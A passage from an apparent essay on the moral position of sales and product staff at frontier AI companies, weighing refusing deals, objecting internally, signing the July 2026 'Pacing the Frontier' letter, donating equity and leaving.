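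The February change is evidence against the claim that Anthropic will stop when it should, though the later delays are weak evidence for it. If a salesperson would have treated the loss of the pledge as decisive in 2025 but found reasons to excuse it in 2026, she should wonder whether she was persuaded by those reasons or by her commission. She can guard against this bias by writing down in advance what would make her leave.

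80,000 Hours advises people to judge a company by costly actions, such as large expenditures, and not just by what its staff say. It thinks most staff are honest but that companies tend to hire people who already believe in them. Sales staff can see some of these costly actions more clearly than outsiders can. For example, they know which customers the company turned away and whether anyone lost a bonus over it.

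If the evidence for the first two claims is poor, the defence fails despite good intentions. If the evidence is only thin, as it is at every frontier company, whether the defence succeeds depends on how much benefit of the doubt an employee may give her employer when other people bear the risk. It seems fair to expect more evidence from her than she would need to gamble her own savings.

### What she can change from inside

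A salesperson can most easily change what she tells customers. She can refuse to say that a model is safer than its tests show, or to promise a new model by March. The first refusal avoids misleading customers, which is a separate wrong from contributing to training, and the second removes one small source of pressure to release the model by a set date. Either refusal reduces her contribution to training only if she sells less as a result.

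A salesperson who refuses a customer reduces the funding for training if she doesn't make up the loss elsewhere. Based on the average for the first half of 2026, turning down a $1 million deal removes about $364,000 of compute for training, research and internal use. If she finds another customer to meet her quota, the funding stays the same, but she may have prevented a harmful use of the model, which is worth doing for its own sake. A product manager has better opportunities to limit training. If she leaves the sharing of users' conversations off by default, less data goes into training, and a colleague's sale doesn't replace that data.

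Companies can refuse business too. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement, and nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter urging them to resist the military's pressure. Anthropic's refusal is some evidence that it will give up money on principle, though the issue was military use, not the pace of training. It also shows how easily a refused customer can go to a competitor.

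Objecting internally might do more than refusing one customer. An account executive who tells her manager that a launch date is careless could delay a risky release. 80,000 Hours suggests that employees who speak up can act as an organisation's conscience, especially in a small company, but admits that in many cases objecting won't make a difference or could backfire. It also thinks criticism carries more weight from someone who is good at her job, so a seller who wants to be heard has a reason to keep selling well, even though her sales fund the training.

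Its other precautions mainly help keep her judgement sound. It recommends staying in touch with people who worry about AI risk, keeping friends whose income doesn't depend on the company, noticing if her job changes, and saving enough money to quit. None of these reduces what her sales contribute, but without them she is less likely to notice when she ought to stop.

### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

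On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow frontier AI development. In the text, reproduced in Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers warn that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They don't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as one for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

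Akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers on the first day. The list had 1,134 named or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, about a tenth of the company's later headcount. Most signers who gave a job title worked in research or engineering, but others included Anthropic's head of small business, one of its public-sector account executives, other sales staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and product managers at Google and Meta. So at least a few commercial staff have publicly connected their employers' work with this danger, even if they haven't said what they think about their own part in it.

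The letter had some political effect. Within a week, Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman, backed it and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. In September, the state lawmakers wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Signing doesn't reduce a seller's contribution, because she can sign and keep selling. It doesn't make up for it either, unless it helps to change what the companies do. It is valuable because it addresses the conditions that many critics say make the training wrong. If governments could make all the companies slow down together, no company could excuse its training by saying that a rival would carry on, and premise 1 might become false. But one more name among more than a thousand adds little to the chance of that. Signing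 was also fairly safe at Anthropic, where Dario Amodei had signed too, so a name from there means less than one from someone whose manager disapproved.

### Moving, donating and leaving

A seller who moves to a job that lowers the risk stops contributing through sales and may do some good. She needn't be a researcher. 80,000 Hours suggests that an operations job that improves a safety team's coordination with the rest of the company can be useful. It also recommends companies that build AI products without advancing frontier models. Before joining one, she should check whose models it uses, because a company that builds its service on Claude sends part of the revenue from every sale to Anthropic.

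Donating equity compensates for an employee's contribution to training without reducing it. An Anthropic employee commenting under Carlsmith's essay says the company matches donations three to one on up to half of their equity for relatively early employees, and one to one on up to a quarter for later employees. A later employee with $2 million in shares could therefore give $500,000 and have the company match it. If she made $20 million in sales in a year, they would pay for at most about $440,000 of safety compute at the July rate. Giving the combined $1 million to independent safety research would fund more than twice as much safety work as her sales did that year. Her sales would still add roughly $7.3 million to training, research and internal use.

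The gift could still leave the world better off than if she had never taken the job. That is a real defence if she intends it from the start and gives the money, but a poor one if she thinks of it only when someone criticises her, or if the shares become worthless before she gives any away.

Giving equity away also reduces, but doesn't remove, the financial interest that might bias her, since a donor who cares about a charity will want the shares it holds to keep their value. Carlsmith decided to accept his equity for now, and mentions donations, but also freedom, security and helping his family. One commenter objected that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by saying it isn't. A junior seller has less influence over such decisions, so her equity is less of a problem for everyone else.

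An employee who leaves stops contributing, except through contracts she has already signed and customers who stay. If the company finds a good replacement, it loses much less than she brought in. She may do more by explaining publicly why she left, particularly since so few commercial staff have. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Anyone who takes such a job intending to speak out if things go wrong has good reason to read the contract before she starts.
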